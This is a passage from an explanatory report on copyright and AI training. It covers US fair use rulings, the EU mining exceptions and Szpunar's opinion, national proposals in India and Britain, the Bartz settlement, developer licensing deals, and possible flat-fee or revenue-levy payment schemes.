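New York's federal precedents also make transformative use central. In 2006 the federal appeals court there considered a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced old concert posters without permission. The publisher had sought a licence but failed to agree on a price. The court held that the lost fee did not count, because copyright owners cannot claim the market for transformative uses. Under these precedents, a judge who finds training transformative can ignore the licensing market, however large it has become, while one who does not will probably count it. The circularity remains, but the judge can resolve it under the first factor by deciding what training is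 for.

### From fair use to price

A US court deciding a fair use case cannot simply allow training at a set price, such as $500 a book. If the training is fair use, the developer owes nothing for permission to copy; otherwise, the copying infringes the copyright owner's exclusive right, and the owner may refuse any offer.

The remedies for infringement put a price on past copying. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 registered books, the minimum comes to $75 million. Congress set these amounts without AI in mind, and they need not be close to what a licence would have cost. Their main effect is to give developers a strong reason to settle.

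Chhabria expected this pressure to lead to payment. Meta had argued that a ruling against it would halt the development of the technology. He called this ridiculous, because the products were expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars. He reasoned that if developers need books as much as they say, they will find a way to pay for them. This is probably true where owners are willing to sell. It does not resolve the developers' concern about owners who cannot be found, and owners who refuse every offer can still block the use unless a judge declines to order the developer to stop.

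The choice between these legal theories therefore affects who can bargain. Under Alsup's approach, an author can sell only a copy of the book. Under Chhabria's, she may have much more to sell, but only if someone can pay economists to prove dilution, which a large publisher or an authors' group could afford more easily than a single novelist. Under the Copyright Office's approach, copyright owners in fields with working licence markets could demand payment, but a blogger whose posts nobody has tried to license probably could not.

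### What was undecided in late 2026

The most important undecided cases are the lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, combined before Judge Sidney Stein in federal court in New York. In the autumn of 2026 the defendants asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published on 3 November by a technology trade association, calls the cases "the latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the issue and argues that training is fair use.

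Stein must follow the New York appeals court's decisions on photocopying, concert posters and Google's book scanning. He may find the rulings from California and Philadelphia persuasive, but he does not have to follow them. The Copyright Alliance wants him to find that training is not transformative, that the Warhol decision weakened the older precedents, and that the knowing use of pirated books weighs heavily against OpenAI. Sag considers training highly transformative and would address pirated sources under the fourth factor, by asking whether the developer avoided paying for lawful access.

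On 29 October 2026, Sag could still cite only two decisions that had found, without a trial, that training a language model on books was fair use: *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. A week later, Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Record companies, film studios and picture agencies have brought their own lawsuits. Evidence of dilution could be stronger in some of these than in *Kadrey*, because a company that wants a stock photograph or background music for an advert often does not care who made it.

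Two bills in Congress address the more basic problem that many owners do not know whether a developer used their work. Under the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, an owner could subpoena a developer's training records if she believed in good faith that it had copied her work. If the developer did not comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act, introduced in the Senate in February 2026, would require developers, before releasing a model, to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had used.

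Neither bill would change fair use or set a fee. But an owner cannot refuse a use or charge for it without knowing about it, so disclosure would help under either a permission rule or a payment rule. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

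## What have other countries decided?

US judges are deciding one lawsuit at a time whether developers may train without permission. The European Union passed a relevant statute in 2019, and a government committee in India has proposed another. The EU and Indian approaches differ mainly over whether owners can refuse. The EU rule lets a developer train on a work unless its owner has objected beforehand. Owners could not object under the Indian plan, but they would receive a royalty.

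The EU rule falls between free use and permission first. Developers may train on a novelist's book without paying her unless she objects, in which case they must leave it out or make an offer she accepts. A novelist who would gladly license her book for $400 therefore has to object first, because few developers will pay for a book they may use for free. A novelist who has never heard of AI training won't know to object, so she is no better off than under free use.

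| Place | What a developer may do | Can the owner refuse? | Does the developer pay? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Train, if the model's output does not infringe | No | No | Ruling by a court in Hangzhou |
| European Union | Train on works it can lawfully access | Yes, by objecting in advance | Only if it buys a licence | Statute, but the EU's top court has not yet applied it to training |
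| India | Train on works it can lawfully access | No | Yes, once it launches a product | Committee proposal of December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Four options under review in December 2025 |

The Chinese ruling comes closest to allowing free use. *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026), a survey by the case-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court allowed training on copyrighted works as long as the model does not produce infringing output. The court reasoned that training is not meant to reproduce the works' original expression, which is close to Lemley and Casey's argument for fair learning. The ruling leaves most authors without a claim, since few can show that a model repeats their sentences.

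### The European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits some copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes two exceptions. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining, but copyright owners can opt out. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.

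The definition fits generative AI awkwardly. A developer does analyse novels for patterns, but it does so to build a model that can write new text, which may compete with the novels. The EU's Court of Justice got its first chance to rule on this when Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two of them about training, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

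An Advocate General gives the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union an independent, non-binding opinion before they rule. Maciej Szpunar (2026) delivered his in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November and advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. Like Company was relying on press publishers' special right over the online use of their articles. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, explains that he found no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles, and did not regard training as an online use in any case.

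Szpunar answered the questions anyway, in case the judges wanted his view. He thought that training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally permits it. He also thought this reading satisfied the EU's version of the Berne Convention test for exceptions.

This is the most authoritative support so far for the view that European developers may train without asking permission. But it is only advice on questions that the Advocate General considered hypothetical, and he warned that some of his views on them were provisional. The judges often follow their Advocates General (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*), but they could decide the case without mentioning training.

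Cornelißen describes two limits that Szpunar placed on the exception. First, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. Second, owners have the right to opt out. On Szpunar's reading, the exception would not have covered the pirated books that Anthropic and Meta downloaded, however transformative their training was.

### How to opt out

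An owner who puts a work online has to opt out in a form that machines can read. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may collect from a website. Szpunar accepted both this method and Google-Extended, Google's own version of it. He thought that even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers could reliably interpret it.

National courts have disagreed about what form a copyright holder's objection must take. According to the law firm Garrigues, a Dutch court asked whether software could in practice detect and process the objection, while a Danish court accepted ordinary text on a public web page. A lenient test favours small publishers, who can write a sentence more easily than they can configure a server. But the more forms an objection can take, the harder it is for a developer to know which works it may use. The difference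 between the two tests should shrink as crawlers get better at reading, since a language model can recognise "no AI training" in a website's terms.

The system suits newspapers better than novelists. A newspaper runs its own website and can edit its robots.txt file in a few minutes. A novelist usually has no control over the sites that sell her book or publish extracts from it, and an objection on her home page may not reach a crawler that finds the text elsewhere. She also can't withdraw her book from models trained before she objected.

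Enforcing an objection is harder still, because the owner does not know what the developer copied. To help, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of what they trained on. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) reports that these duties took effect in August 2025, but that providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

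The summaries will probably disappoint authors, because the European Commission's template lets a company describe private datasets in general terms, without naming particular works. A novelist who reads that a model was trained on "licensed and public books" still won't know whether hers was among them. Kochetkov points out that copyright owners have no other routine source of information. Kochetkov also examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mostly from the EU and the United States, and found none that gives developers a general duty to credit the authors whose works they train on.

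Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defends the opt-out as a compromise. Developers don't have to negotiate a licence for every work, and owners who care can keep theirs out. Biga thinks an exception without an opt-out would add more to economic output, and suggests the choice is how much of that gain to give up to strengthen creators' position. Meta paid for the research, and this framing favours the company because it starts from the developer's gain and treats the author's right as a loss. But Biga is right that a legislature can't give both the easiest access to developers and the highest income to owners.

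### Two German rulings

German courts have considered both the collection of training data and the finished model. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used his pictures to build datasets for AI training. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim under the research exception. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes that the court did not decide whether the commercial exception would also apply. A higher court in Hamburg likewise found that the dataset fell within the mining exceptions, and in February 2026 the case was on appeal again.

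The research exception makes the non-profit's position fairly safe, but it does not automatically protect those who use its dataset. A company that downloads the same photographs to train a commercial image model makes its own copies and would need to rely on Article 4, which lets the photographers opt out. Even so, a dataset built for research makes it much easier for companies to find pictures whose owners never objected.

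The developer lost the other case. GEMA, the German music society that once fought over home taping, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated. The Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, and treated the output as proof that they were "reproducibly included in the models".

The Munich ruling does not necessarily contradict the Hamburg ones. An exception for copies made to analyse works can cover a temporary dataset without covering a copy that stays in the product. But developers can't easily tell in advance which works a model will memorise. If every memorised lyric infringes, a developer that follows the mining rules at each step may still end up with an unlawful model.

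In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń makes this objection more strongly, arguing that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the mining exceptions and that courts would struggle to enforce such a rule because developers cannot selectively remove what a model has memorised. The rule would also favour companies that keep their models private over those that let anyone download them. These are good reasons for courts to be careful about remedies, but less convincing reasons to deny the songwriters any claim, since a company that sells access to their lyrics would normally need a licence, however it stored them.

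The two lines of cases have different consequences for pricing. Under the Munich ruling, owners of famous songs could demand payment because models tend to memorise famous works, while owners of obscure photographs could only opt out of training.

### Can publishers who refuse get a price?

Szpunar advised the judges to focus on the answers Gemini gives its users. When a user asks about the news, Gemini fetches current articles and writes an answer from them. Like Company's main example was an article about a singer, Kozsó, who dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, when asked for a summary, added a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which the article had mentioned.

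Szpunar advised that such an answer can infringe the publisher's right in two situations. In one, the chatbot has reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. In the other, the answer goes beyond repeating the article's facts, which is allowed, and copies its wording or presentation so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He did not think the dolphin summary appeared to meet this test.

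Szpunar expected these rules to leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Szpunar himself noted that Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a website that blocks them may become harder to find in search. A publisher that refuses could lose most of its readers, while Google could answer the same question from another newspaper. Schrepel also found that none of the five competition authorities that have examined the market since 2020 had reached Szpunar's conclusion.

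This criticism is strong for live news but weaker for training. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal against training, which should let a publisher refuse that use without disappearing from search. The signal doesn't cover fetching articles for answers. Even for training, one newspaper's refusal makes little difference to a developer if a hundred others don't refuse. A right to refuse brings in money only if losing the work would matter to the developer, or if many owners refuse together.

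The opinion also contains an argument for a set price. Schrepel lists the opinion's assumptions about the market, including that licensing works individually would be costly, that free training would reduce licensing revenue, and that a tariff may be better than separate deals when bargaining costs are high. Szpunar read the current statute as allowing free training, but he acknowledged the main economic reason for a system like the one India has proposed.

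### India's compulsory licence

India's Copyright Act has no clear exception for data mining or AI training, which leaves both developers and copyright owners at legal risk, as Takshashila Institution's *DPIIT's attempt at bridging AI training and copyright* (2025) explains. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the country's Copyright Office, appointed an eight-member committee to study the problem. On 8 December the department published the first part of the committee's working paper, titled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment".

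India's DPIIT committee recommended a compulsory licence covering every work that a developer can lawfully access, according to Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* (2025). Instead of finding owners and negotiating with them, developers would pay a royalty to a central body chosen by the government, and that body would pass the money on. Creators would lose the ability to opt out, which Bansal (2025) highlighted in the headline *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out*.

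Developers would owe the royalty only once they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*. This helps start-ups, which could train first and pay later, but it shifts some of the risk to authors. If a company trains on a million books and then abandons the model, it pays nothing, although it made the same copies as a company whose model succeeded. Suppliers such as the firms that rent out computers for training expect payment in both cases.

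The condition of lawful access leaves owners a little control. A developer could not use the licence to take an unpublished manuscript or break through a paywall. But a novelist has to sell her book to earn a living from it, and a developer can buy a copy once it is on sale, so she could avoid the licence only by keeping the book from readers too.

Neither side had asked for a mandatory licence. Technology companies wanted a free exception for data mining, and creators wanted voluntary licences, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The Indian committee rejected both. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that it also rejected a broad extension of fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart of fair use.

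Developers and authors each have a reasonable complaint. A developer that would owe nothing under US fair use or the EU exception would have to pay for the same training in India. *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) raises a version of this concern in its title. The word "tax" fits if the copying does authors no wrong and little harm, because the royalty would then only move money from one industry to another. If authors already have the right to stop the copying, the word fits less well, because the royalty would compensate them for losing that right.

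If Indian law already forbids unlicensed training, as the lack of an exception suggests, authors there would be giving up a right under the proposal, unlike the American composers of 1909. The proposal avoids deciding whether the law forbids it, which *DPIIT proposes licensing fee for AI companies that train on copyrighted content* describes as bypassing a thorny question.

India's plan may conflict with the Berne Convention. Szpunar found that training without payment does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, but European owners can opt out and sell licences, which Indian owners could not do under the plan. India would have to argue that the royalty makes up for this. The plan was still a working paper when Scaria wrote in May 2026.

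### Payment rights in Belgium

A Belgian law passed in 2022 shows how a European country might guarantee payment without ending the right to refuse. It gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms even after they have assigned their exclusive rights to a producer. They cannot waive or sell this right to payment, and collecting societies claim the money for them. The law also sets up a procedure for press publishers and online services to negotiate. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify challenged the law, as did several of the largest record companies.

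Szpunar gave his opinion on this case too, on 19 November 2026. He thought that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, although he considered some details of the Belgian scheme unlawful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), his conditions were that a press publisher must be free to refuse the use of its articles or to allow it for free, and that neither side can be forced to sign a contract.

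The case is not about AI, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use of press articles, so his conditions for publishers would not apply directly to training. But they suggest that an EU country could not copy the Indian plan unchanged for chatbots that fetch the news. The Belgian model also addresses a problem that a single national royalty can easily miss. A novelist who has signed her rights over to a publisher may receive little of what a developer pays, unless the law reserves part of it for her.

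### Britain's four options

In December 2025, British ministers listed four options for AI training on copyrighted works: leave the law alone, require a licence in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out like the EU's. They did not list a compulsory licence. Kochetkov reports that they preferred the exception with an opt-out.

More than 11,500 people and organisations answered the government's consultation. Of these, 88% favoured licences in all cases and 3% favoured the government's preferred option. This is good evidence that creators who follow the issue do not think an opt-out is an adequate substitute for permission, and the photographers surveyed in January 2026 felt much the same. Kochetkov reads the result as something like a public mandate, which is too strong because people choose whether to answer a consultation, and authors and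 musicians had more reason than most to do so.

The UK Parliament postponed the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 neither prohibits unlicensed training nor creates an opt-out. It gave ministers until 18 March 2026 to publish an economic assessment of the options and a report on how developers use copyright works. A separate bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in March 2025, would require organisations that train AI to report all the third-party material they used and give assurances that they had informed consent. That would come close to requiring permission before training, but few bills from individual members become law without the government's support.

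The main British court case did not settle whether training needs permission. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, but its copyright claim did not extend to training outside the UK. The High Court instead ruled on the model itself, holding that it was not an infringing copy because there was no proof that it stored Getty's photographs. That decision was also under appeal in February 2026.

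### Trained in one country, sold in another

Getty's difficulty is common. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. Suppose a French novelist opts out under the EU rules, but a company copies her book on servers in California, trains a model there and sells the model in Paris. US law would ordinarily determine whether the training was lawful, so her opt-out may have no effect.

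Recital 106 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce it, is meant to close this gap. It implies that companies offering general-purpose models in the EU must comply with the Act's copyright rules wherever they trained the models. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) argues that this creates uncertainty because it applies the Act to conduct that copyright law leaves to other countries. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the recital is meant to stop developers from choosing the country with the loosest rules, but Quintais thinks it causes more confusion than clarity.

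Regulators may still be able to enforce part of it. They can check whether a company has a policy on opt-outs and has published its summary without proving that it infringed copyright in California. This helps the French novelist only indirectly, since a company can break its duty to regulators without owing her anything.

Whether a model contains copies matters more when it was trained abroad than in a domestic case. If the weights contain a song, as the Munich court held, then storing the model on a server in Germany makes a copy in Germany, wherever the training took place. Under the London court's ruling, a copyright owner can use this argument in Britain only if she can prove that the model stores her work. The argument based on output is simpler, because a chatbot that outputs a novel to a reader in Paris has reproduced it for someone in France. But both arguments help only the minority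 of authors whose works a model can repeat.

A government that wants to charge for training faces the same problem. If it charges for copies made within its borders, a developer can avoid paying by training elsewhere. A royalty due when a product goes on sale, as in the Indian plan, is harder to avoid if the law also applies it to models trained abroad. The developer would then have to pay or give up the country's customers.

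## What have AI developers paid for works?

Developers have paid for some works while courts and governments argue over whether they have to. The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in the *Bartz* case. That money was for taking pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay it after a judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use. Other developers have bought licences, mostly from news publishers. Many of these licences also let a chatbot fetch and quote current articles, so their prices rarely show what training alone is worth.

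### The Bartz settlement

Before the planned trial over piracy, Judge Alsup let three authors represent everyone who owned rights in certain books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide by the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, points out that this class action covered only piracy. Alsup's ruling on training therefore binds no one in the class except the three authors.

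The settlement lists 482,460 books, although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and it had to be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions let every owner in the class claim statutory damages, but they excluded unregistered books and many foreign ones, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes. Several Italian publishers asked the court to widen the settlement, but the judge refused. Owners of unlisted books can still sue.

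At the maximum of $150,000 per book, Anthropic could have owed more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. At the minimum of $750, it would have owed about $362 million. The settlement is roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that it was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) explains that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal.

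The lawyers first asked for $300 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. After those fees and about $21 million in expenses, roughly $1.378 billion remained. Owners claimed 440,490 of the books, so each book should earn about $3,127 plus interest. The payment per book depended on how many other owners filed claims. In March 2026, when owners had claimed only 264,809 books, it would have been about $4,876, according to the Authors Guild.

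Anthropic is paying in instalments. The administrator planned to send the first instalment of $2,203.56 per book in the week of 23 November 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the second will be around $930.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about its later conduct or its models' output. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but not its models, and it told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on either library. Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme, credit for authors in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, but the judge held that these demands went beyond the settlement. Owners of 1,802 books opted out in time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic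 Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that some owners are suing separately.

The payment of about $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to the price of a training licence. It reflects the risk of statutory damages for piracy, and it is the same for a bestseller as for a forgotten book. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on the same book for the price of a second-hand copy. Part of the payment may have been for the owners' agreement to give up claims over past copying for training, which an appeals court might have revived, but it did not include permission for future training.

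### Licences for news

News publishers have signed the largest reported licences. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, is worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *News Corp CEO Robert Thomson warns AI companies scraping without paying* (Tobitt, 2026). Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta can use current articles in its AI products and the archives for training, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*.

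Amazon's deal with the *New York Times* also covers both uses. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that Amazon can train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts through products such as Alexa. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima cited unnamed sources who put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year. That is nearly 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue.

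Most of these figures come from press reports. Everything-PR (2026), a trade site that tracks more than 40 publisher deals, warns that both parties have confirmed the terms of only a minority. The reports also don't give the share of each fee that pays for training.

That makes any price per word uncertain, and a newspaper and a developer could sign the same contract while valuing a word very differently. Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 articles a day of 800 words each, or 58.4 million words a year, and receives $25 million for a year's license. If the developer wants only the new articles, it pays about $428,000 per million words. If it also wants an archive of five billion words and values every word equally, it pays about $5,000 per million.

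Microsoft plans to pay separately for the use of works in AI answers. Columbia Journalism Review describes a marketplace where publishers earn money when an AI product uses their content, with Microsoft's assistant Copilot as the first buyer. These payments depend on how often people ask about the news, and are weak evidence of the value of training.

### Books, journals, pictures and music

The best-known licence for books comes closer to a price for training. In November 2024 HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, asked some of its authors to let a technology company train on their books for three years, for $5,000 per title, half of which would go to the author. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith made the offer public and turned it down for his picture book *Santa's Husband*. He could keep his book out of the deal because HarperCollins asked each author first.

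Academic authors have had less choice. Wiley said in 2024 that it expected $44 million from two AI licences and that its authors could not opt out. Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, announced an initial payment of more than $10 million from Microsoft. Neither publisher gave the number of works, so any price per article would be a guess.

AI developers have paid much less for pictures than for books. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the picture agency Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images for two to four cents each. Shutterstock's finance chief told Reuters that its first deals with large technology companies were worth $25 million to $50 million each. The deals covered hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files. If a $25 million deal covered 250 million files, the developer would have paid ten cents a file.

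Shutterstock passes on part of this money through its Contributor Fund, which it announced in 2022. The fund pays photographers in proportion to how many of their files are in the datasets Shutterstock sells. A photographer with 1,000 files in the deal at ten cents per file would receive less than $100, because Shutterstock keeps a share. The fund is cheap to run, since the agency already has its contributors' details and a way to pay them. But because payment depends on the number of files, a carefully staged portrait can earn the same as a snapshot.

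Prices for music are mostly secret. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service, and Warner Music reached a similar deal with Udio's rival Suno the next month. None of the companies published a price per song. Other owners are still in court. Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) describes a lawsuit music publishers filed against Anthropic in January 2026 over its alleged use of pirate libraries.

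### Why the prices differ

The table assumes a 100,000-word book and a second-hand copy that costs $10. The head of Defined.ai, a company that sells training data, gave Reuters the price for general text in 2024.

| What the developer pays for | Price | Price per million words |
|---|---|---|
| A second-hand book to scan | $10 | $100 |
| General text from a data seller | $0.001 per word | $1,000 |
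| A book in the *Bartz* settlement | About $3,000 | $30,000 |
| A HarperCollins book for three years | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The paperback and the licensed book may contain the same words, so quality does not explain such a wide range of prices. The HarperCollins buyer paid 500 times as much for permission, and perhaps for a clean file and good relations with a large publisher. That premium makes sense only if training without permission might be unlawful. US judges face the same circularity when they consider lost licence fees, because the fees count as a loss only if training requires a licence.

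News publishers can charge AI developers every year because a model trained last year does not contain today's news. A novel does not go out of date in this way, so a developer that has a lawful copy has little reason to pay for it again.

A developer will also pay more for material it can't get elsewhere. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' discussions. In his 2025 ruling, Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained without any books by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. The cost of those substitutes limits what authors could charge, even if they bargained together.

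Bargaining power also affects what owners are paid. News Corp can afford to sue, and a developer can license several of its newspapers in one contract. A blogger has only a few thousand words to offer, and contacting her would cost more than her posts are worth. Developers also could not pay every owner the high prices that a few receive. At the *Bartz* rate, the 10 trillion words that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 would have cost $300 billion.

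### Why Meta and Anthropic did not license books

Meta at first wanted to license books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the ruling in *Kadrey*. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, which would have bought 20,000 titles at the HarperCollins price. But individual authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for training, and no organisation could license those rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price.

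In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, a library of pirated books, to test whether the books were useful. It planned to license those or similar works if they were. In spring 2023, after the question reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead. It abandoned its licensing talks with publishers after confirming that LibGen held most of the books that some of those publishers could offer.

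Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Zuckerberg in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that Meta dropped licensing negotiations at Zuckerberg's direction (Holland & Knight, 2026). Gadget Review's *Zuckerberg Allegedly Personally Ordered the Scraping of Copyrighted Material To Train AI* mentions a proposed licensing budget of $200 million. No court has ruled on these allegations.

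Anthropic first got books from pirate libraries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Bartz* that Anthropic had many places to buy books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team bought millions of printed books instead.

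Meta's difficulties support the economic case for a set price, because finding and asking every author is expensive. They are weaker evidence that a market for books could not work. Meta gave up within months, once it had the same books for free, and HarperCollins later showed that a publisher can ask its authors. Kadrey and the twelve other plaintiffs all said they were open to licensing their books for training, but Meta had not asked any of them.

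### Who receives the money

The *Bartz* settlement pays per book, and several people may have a claim to each payment. For novels and most other general books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. Co-authors divide the author's half, so two of them would receive about $750 each from a $3,000 payment. Authors who publish their own books, or who have regained their rights from a publisher, keep the whole payment.

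Large publishers do well from this arrangement. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Strauss, 2026) quotes Bloomsbury as saying that the list includes 14,087 of its titles. Its half, $1,500 per title, comes to about $21 million before fees. Its authors would receive the same total, divided among thousands of people.

The settlement sets no default split for textbooks. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that textbook authors must work out a percentage from their contracts, most of which don't cover money from infringement. The Authors Guild has also heard from authors of older books who claimed the whole payment because they believed their rights had returned to them, then learned that the publisher had claimed half. The first round of payments leaves out disputed books, and a court-appointed official will decide any dispute the parties cannot settle.

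An author who has signed away her copyright but still earns royalties can claim a share alongside the publisher, because US law treats her as a "beneficial" owner. An author who sold all her rights for a single fee is not a beneficial owner. Many academics are in the same position, since journals often require them to hand over the copyright and pay no royalties. Some authors also lost out because their publishers had failed to register their books, which kept the books off the list. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

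Payments for news licences go to companies, which usually own what their staff write. Leidig and Hyde argue in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* that many reporters have seen little of the money. A publisher might use it to keep reporters employed, but the reported terms don't require that. The people who write Reddit's posts are even less likely to be paid, because Google's fee goes to the company that runs the site.

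Creators without a publisher, an agency or a collecting society are the least likely to be paid for training. A self-published novelist keeps her entire *Bartz* payment if she registered her book in time, but a developer looking for a licence has little reason to contact her about one novel. Developers have just as little reason to contact bloggers, or photographers who post pictures only on their own websites, and most of them have never received an offer.

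## How could a price be calculated, and what would it change?

Private deals leave out most bloggers, self-published novelists and independent photographers, so a scheme meant to pay everyone needs a rule for calculating what each person is owed. The rule has to determine how much developers pay in total and how to divide the money. A flat fee per work does both. A levy on revenue sets only the total, so a government could combine it with a formula that divides the money by measuring each owner's contribution.

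### A flat fee per work

A flat fee is the easiest price to calculate. Congress chose one for piano rolls in 1909, and the *Bartz* settlement pays the same amount for every book. A developer can work out its bill before it starts training, and nobody has to estimate how much a particular novel contributed to the model.

Copyright law counts a holiday photograph and a long novel as one work each, which is a problem for a flat fee per work. At $17 per work, a photographer with 9,000 pictures on public view, the average in the January 2026 survey of British photographers, would receive $153,000, while a novelist with nine books would receive $153. Separate rates for pictures and books would remove the worst of this disparity. Trollope's objection of 1877 would still apply within each category, because a single rate would pay the same for a work of history that took ten years as for a thriller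 that took two months.

Paying by the number of works also rewards people for supplying more of them. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, warns that creators may upload large numbers of AI-generated files to claim a bigger share, unless the scheme can detect them. Current detection tools often fail on resized or rotated images and on images from generators they were not trained on. If detection fails, the scheme would pay for material that makes future models worse.

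### A levy on revenue

In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. A 1% levy would have raised $170 million, or $17 per work if divided equally among ten million works. That would come to $68 a year if revenue stayed the same. At 5%, the highest rate Germany set for tape recorders in 1965, each work would earn $85 a quarter. But if a billion web pages, photographs and forum posts shared the 1% levy, each would earn 17 cents, less than it would cost to find the owner and send the money.

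A levy grows with the industry, unlike the two-cent royalty that Congress left unchanged for almost seventy years. Calculating it requires knowing how much of a developer's revenue comes from AI, but not how many copies the developer made. AI revenue is simple to work out for a firm that mainly sells access to its models, but harder for Google, which also builds AI into its search engine and office software.

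Like the levy on blank tapes, a levy on AI revenue would be imprecise. A company that earns most of its money from software that writes code would pay novelists at the same rate as one that sells AI-written novels. Unless the law exempted it, a developer that trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright works would also pay, so developers would have less reason to buy licences.

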